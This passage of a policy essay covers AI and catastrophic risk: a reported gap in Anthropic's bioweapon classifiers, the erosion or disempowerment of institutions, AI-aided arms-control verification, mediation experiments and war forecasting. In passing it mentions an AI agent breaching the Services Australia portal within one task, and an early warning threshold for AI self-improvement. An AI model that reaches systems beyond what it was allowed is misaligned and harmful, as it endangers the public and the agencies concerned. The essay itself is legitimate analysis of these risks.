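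Anthropic's case for secrecy is strongest in biology, where a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. It also applies to some extent to AI research, where publishing a faster method could speed up competitors. But a company also has a commercial reason to keep such methods private, so an outsider can't easily tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone.

The same dependence affects biological security. The August report also disclosed a gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap is not evidence that any contractor sought such help.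 But a health ministry estimating the danger that year would have counted on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and the public learned of the gap only when the company disclosed it.

### Whether institutions will erode or adapt

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that courts, universities and the press work because people in them develop expertise, question decisions and deal with one another. They expect AI to damage institutions, even without leaks or security breaches, by eroding expertise, cutting questioning short and isolating people. In a health agency, junior staff might stop working through outbreak data because software summarises it for them. Ten years later, the agency would have fewer people able to notice that a summary was wrong.

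Some evidence supports the first step. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused the drop. The figures also leave out what doctors gained while using the AI. A loss of skill matters most when the software fails or is used on something new, such as a new disease.

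The persuasion experiments found that AI can change opinions on a policy, but nobody has shown that it has lowered trust in health or climate agencies. Americans' trust in their federal government fell long before modern chatbots. In surveys compiled by the Pew Research Center, the share who trusted it most of the time dropped from about three quarters in 1958 to about a fifth in the early 2010s.

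*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument. Governments have to take some account of what people want because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have to because they need workers and customers. These reasons weaken if AI does more of the work. Organisations replace people to keep up with their competitors, so this can happen without a machine seizing power. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers lobby for laws that suit them.

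If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that earned most of its revenue from automated industries would have one less reason to protect its workforce from a pandemic. Governments that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, and some of them spend generously on public health, so losing that reason may not be decisive. The full process that Kulveit and colleagues describe hasn't happened anywhere, so their account is a forecast based on how institutions behaved in the past.

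Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take AI to be transformative, but they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. Two of them made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. The 2026 paper presents institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who stop at that observation, and they ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe. In a pandemic, the speed of safe testing could affect how many people die before a vaccine is ready.

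Kulveit and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues both think that the need for people slows AI's effects on institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove that need, while Kapoor and colleagues expect it to last long enough for reform. Organisations would have less time to reform if AI began to improve itself quickly. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced in their first open-ended tests. METR's view that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold suggests that rapid self-improvement could be closer, though that threshold is far short of full automation.

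The Medicare breach shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Moving slowly can protect an institution from its own hasty decisions, but it gives little protection from other people's AI systems. Services Australia didn't have to adopt any AI to be affected. An agent on the other side of the world reached its portal within one task, and the government reacted slowly.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Vaccine factories that can switch quickly to a new disease would help against a natural virus, an accident or an attack, so governments could act before they had settled who was to blame. This is especially useful because the treaty on biological weapons gives them no reliable way to find out. However, resilience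 costs money, and it is least useful against the disasters that some researchers fear most, which would leave nobody able to recover.

Some of this would be easy to test. For example, the Australian government could send a new warning to the inbox that received OpenAI's email and time how long it takes to reach the prime minister's office.

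## How AI could make coordination easier

AI could also make human-caused catastrophes less likely by making it cheaper to check whether a government is keeping an agreement, helping rivals find terms they can both accept, and giving leaders a better idea of how much they would lose by going to war. Of these ideas, the plans for checking agreements are the most detailed, and several concern nuclear and biological weapons.

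### Counting missiles from orbit

Since New START expired, no treaty has let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's missile bases. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by satellite. Each country would help the other's satellites see what they need to count. A check might go like this:

1. Each government declares how many missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers it has.
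2. Satellites photograph the bases with cameras and with radar, which works at night and through cloud.
3. Software compares new images with old ones, picks out what has changed, and counts the aircraft or vehicles.
4. The host opens its silo doors as a satellite passes, to show which silos hold missiles.
5. Analysts compare the count with the declaration and ask about any difference.

AI is most useful for comparing satellite images and counting the objects in them, because satellites now take far more pictures than people can study. People can still find a great deal without AI. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Software could repeat that kind of search across whole countries every week.

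Satellites can't see through roofs or tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy. If a country uncovered the top of a missile for a passing satellite, the other side could count the objects there, but it would learn only the maximum number of warheads the missile might carry. Morić and Korda accept this uncertainty because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a precedent. The US Senate never ratified it, but the US and the Soviet Union observed its limits until 1986, relying largely on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

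The same software could help an attacker find the launchers. But a treaty inspector only needs to count them now and then, perhaps while they are parked at their bases, whereas an attacker has to know where each one is when the missiles arrive. A treaty could therefore allow occasional counts without making states reveal where their launchers patrol.

Better detection can also make a treaty easier to negotiate. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about a ban on all nuclear tests only over the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory, writes Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*. The Soviet Union would allow two or three, and the United States wanted seven. The Americans wanted inspectors because their instruments couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. With fewer doubtful tremors to investigate, they could have accepted fewer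 inspections. Researchers are still working on the smallest explosions, and *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses AI to estimate the size of very small tests from the gamma rays they leave behind.

### Ten violations among ten thousand sites

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites and 10 of them are breaking it. Software catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of innocent sites.

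| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating sites | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent sites | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. The software would still be very useful to inspectors, who could visit 109 sites instead of 10,000 and find nine of the ten violations.

The software could also damage trust between countries. A country with 100 innocent sites has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each time the software runs. If rivals announced every alarm, they would mostly be accusing innocent countries, and a country that really was cheating could point to the hundred false alarms and claim that its own was another. An even larger share of the alarms would be false if the treaty worked. If it deterred nine of the ten violators, the software would find at most one violation and still raise about 100 false alarms.

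Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than detecting every violation. Perfect detection would make 10 of 110 alarms real, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make 9 of 19 real. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) sets a similar target for finding nuclear warheads hidden on satellites, which the treaty bans from orbit. Its design has a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead among a large group of satellites, and its false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce at most about ten false cases. The design uses spacecraft carrying radiation detectors rather than better image software.

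Inspectors could also check every flagged site a second time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about eight real alarms and one false one would remain. But a second AI model looking at the same photographs would probably misread the same unusual buildings as the first. Trade records would be a better second check, and a site visit would be better still.

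The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already separates finding suspicious sites from investigating them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), its leads on secret facilities come from sources such as satellite images, trade data and tips from intelligence agencies, and the tips seem irreplaceable. In countries that have accepted only the basic inspection agreement, the agency can do little to follow up a lead, so it doesn't certify that those countries have no secret facilities. After investigators uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, governments drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites.

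AI could give inspectors many more leads, but a government still has to let the inspectors in. If it refuses, easier detection might only add to the suspicions that nobody can settle.

### The American plan for biological weapons

In a speech to the United Nations on 23 September 2025, President Trump promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had been wary of verification since it rejected the draft inspection system in 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

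The United States did little to follow up on the proposal, which had taken up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. When the convention's members met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper on the idea and held a lunchtime event instead. At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", a much weaker promise than the president's. Most of DiNanno's examples, such as detecting outbreaks early and screening orders for synthetic DNA, had little to do with verification.

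By August 2026 the members were still negotiating a report on how to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' daily account of that month's session, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), records no American proposal for an AI system. On the first day the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification. By the end, delegates had agreed on about 93.5% of the draft, including nearly everything on what future talks about verification might cover, but those would only be talks in a new working group. The final session is due to start on 7 December 2026. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), that leaves just five days of negotiation before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the previous review conference, warned that without agreement the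 whole process "risks imploding".

The technical problem is also much harder than counting missiles. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley point out in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) that legitimate and forbidden research often look the same, and that sources such as scientific papers and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread. The false alarm rate would probably be far above 1%. The convention also has no body that could assess an AI system's finding or hear a country's objection to it.

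#### A more modest use

AI could help sooner with the yearly declarations that members are supposed to exchange. Of the convention's 189 members, 60 have sent one every year since 2020, 76 have sent them in some years, and 53 have sent none. Smith and colleagues attribute gaps like these more to staff shortages than to unwillingness. A language model could collect the facts from several ministries, draft the form and flag anything that contradicts last year's version, though nobody has yet used one for this.

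More declarations would show more clearly what normal research looks like, which should reduce false alarms. They would be less useful for catching a determined cheat, who could use the same software to make a false declaration consistent.

#### Cheats and distrust

Other tools would help cheats too. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a country could use AI to work out what monitoring systems can detect, and then deceive them. Satellite pictures are also becoming easier to fake. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* listed a post attacking a new Google feature that can make deepfake satellite images. Inspectors can guard against fakes by getting images directly from several satellite operators, but the public may react to a fake before inspectors have checked it.

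A government may also distrust a system that its rival built. Fluegel suggests keeping Trump interested by presenting the work as a way to export American AI. That might win support in Washington, but it would give Russia and China a reason to suspect the results. Each side could instead run its own software on the same images and discuss only the sites where the results differ. Many poorer countries lack the computing power and expertise to do this, so they would have to accept conclusions they could not check.

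Good AI surveillance could weaken support for shared inspections. Uppsala University (2026) finds that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it. If AI lets the strongest countries detect cheating themselves, they may see less reason to pay for inspectors whose reports everyone can read.

### Finding terms both sides can accept

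A lot of negotiation is clerical work, which AI can already do well. At the August session in Geneva, delegates noticed that an earlier agreement asked for information "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. They had to compare all six official language versions to establish that only the English one was ambiguous. Some delegations consisted of a single person, who couldn't follow several small groups meeting at once. A language model that compares texts and summarises proposals would help these delegations most.

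Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted possible statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose one by simulating a vote. Members then criticised the statement, and the machine revised it.

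Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time when the alternative was written by another participant acting as mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the AI's mediation. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

This early result was promising, but the test was fairly easy. The human mediators were members of the public rather than professionals, and a 56% preference is only slightly better than even. Nobody had to give up territory or weapons, or explain the compromise to an angry parliament. The machine also did not check whether anyone's claims were true.

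Konya and colleagues used related methods with people on opposite sides of a war. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024 with about 138 participants, including Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Language models helped draft shared statements, and the system favoured those with support on both sides. The final statements, which included demands to world leaders, all had at least 84% agreement from each side.

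That is impressive so soon after October 2023, but the participants already worked for peace. The study had no comparison group with an ordinary mediator, so it can't show how much the AI contributed. It also doesn't show that the two governments, or most of their voters, would accept the same wording.

#### The trouble with secret minimums

An AI mediator might help governments negotiate by receiving information they would not share with each other. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, and each would accept 0.4. Neither wants to admit this, because the other would then offer exactly 0.4 and keep the rest. Each could tell the mediator its minimum in confidence, and the mediator could announce only that a deal was possible.

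But each state would still have a reason to exaggerate its minimum. If both claimed to need 0.55, the mediator would wrongly report that no deal was possible. A more capable model might infer that they were bluffing, but a government is unlikely to give its true minimum to software that its rival may have built or hacked. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI changed people's minds more than skilled human persuaders did, give governments another reason for caution.

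Negotiators can also use AI to get more for themselves. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents did well overall, but dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. A rich country with a better model might therefore reach more agreements and still leave its poorer partners feeling cheated, which would make those agreements less likely to last.

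Better wording also can't solve the commitment problem. Solving it takes something outside the text, such as inspectors, foreign troops or a slower shift in power.

### Forecasting what a war would cost

Leaders sometimes go to war because each side is too confident of winning. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each expects to lose 0.1 from the fighting. Each also thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, though they can't both be right. Each then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and no peaceful split can give both of them that much.

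A trusted forecast could restore a deal by correcting the two sides' beliefs about either their chances of winning or their losses from fighting. If both sides accepted that their chances were 50%, each would expect 0.4 from war. If they stayed just as overconfident about winning but learned that each would lose 0.25 from the fighting, each would expect 0.45. In either case, both sides would prefer any split that gave each of them more than it expected from war.

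AI forecasters are getting close to the best human ones. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the probabilities that people and language models give for future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is roughly the difference between always giving the correct outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%.

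The institute's trend line suggested that the models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so they may already have caught up. Specialised systems have also done well. In the summer of 2025, an AI forecaster from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an international forecasting contest.

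These contests mostly use questions that can be answered within weeks or months, because the organisers need answers to score. But a government deciding whether to fight wants to know about a war that may last for years. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian leaders expected a quick victory, and some American officials thought Kyiv could fall within days. The outcome depended heavily on how hard Ukrainians would fight, which was difficult to predict from past data. There are no past cases of nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

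Governments also hide the facts that a joint forecast would need, such as war plans and weaknesses in their defences. AI forecasts may be most useful inside a single government. In some governments, an adviser who says a war will be long and expensive can lose influence or even their job. Forecasts from software with a good public record on thousands of other questions might be harder to dismiss, as long as officials don't keep rewording the question until they get the answer they want.

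Accurate forecasts could also make a preventive war more likely by showing a declining state how far it is about to fall behind. Forecasts can correct mistakes about the situation, but they can't help when both sides understand it perfectly and still want incompatible things.

### Which dangers each tool could offset

Each tool fits some of the routes to catastrophe much better than others.

| Tool | Dangers it could reduce | Dangers it would leave |
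|---|---|---|
| Cheaper checking | Fear of a secret arms build-up; false reports of military movements | Work that looks innocent or happens indoors; rivals that gain from cheating openly |
| Help with terms | Talks that fail through confusion or lack of staff; public hostility to compromise | Promises that nobody can enforce; crises that last minutes |
| Better forecasts | Overconfidence about winning; neglect of pandemics and other shared dangers | Real shifts in power; risks that fall mainly on other people |

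Using AI to check compliance with agreements would probably help most with nuclear arms control. Satellites can already detect most of the launchers, the two largest nuclear powers have relied on such methods before, and an error in one count would not necessarily be disastrous. It would help much less with limits on AI itself, because satellites can locate a large data centre but can't reveal what the chips inside are computing.

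In a military crisis, better sensors could save lives by exposing a false alarm. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list more reliable warning as one benefit of new commercial technology for nuclear security, but they also list new threats to the weapons themselves. Mediation would usually be too slow for such a crisis, but it might do more in the months before by helping rivals agree on hotlines and on which exercises to announce.

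These tools do least to reduce the danger from the race between AI companies. Forecasts might persuade executives that the shared danger is large enough to justify slowing down, and inspections might reassure them that their rivals are doing the same. But a better forecast would not deter a company that correctly expects to profit from a risk borne mostly by the public, so legislators would have to make the company pay for that risk.
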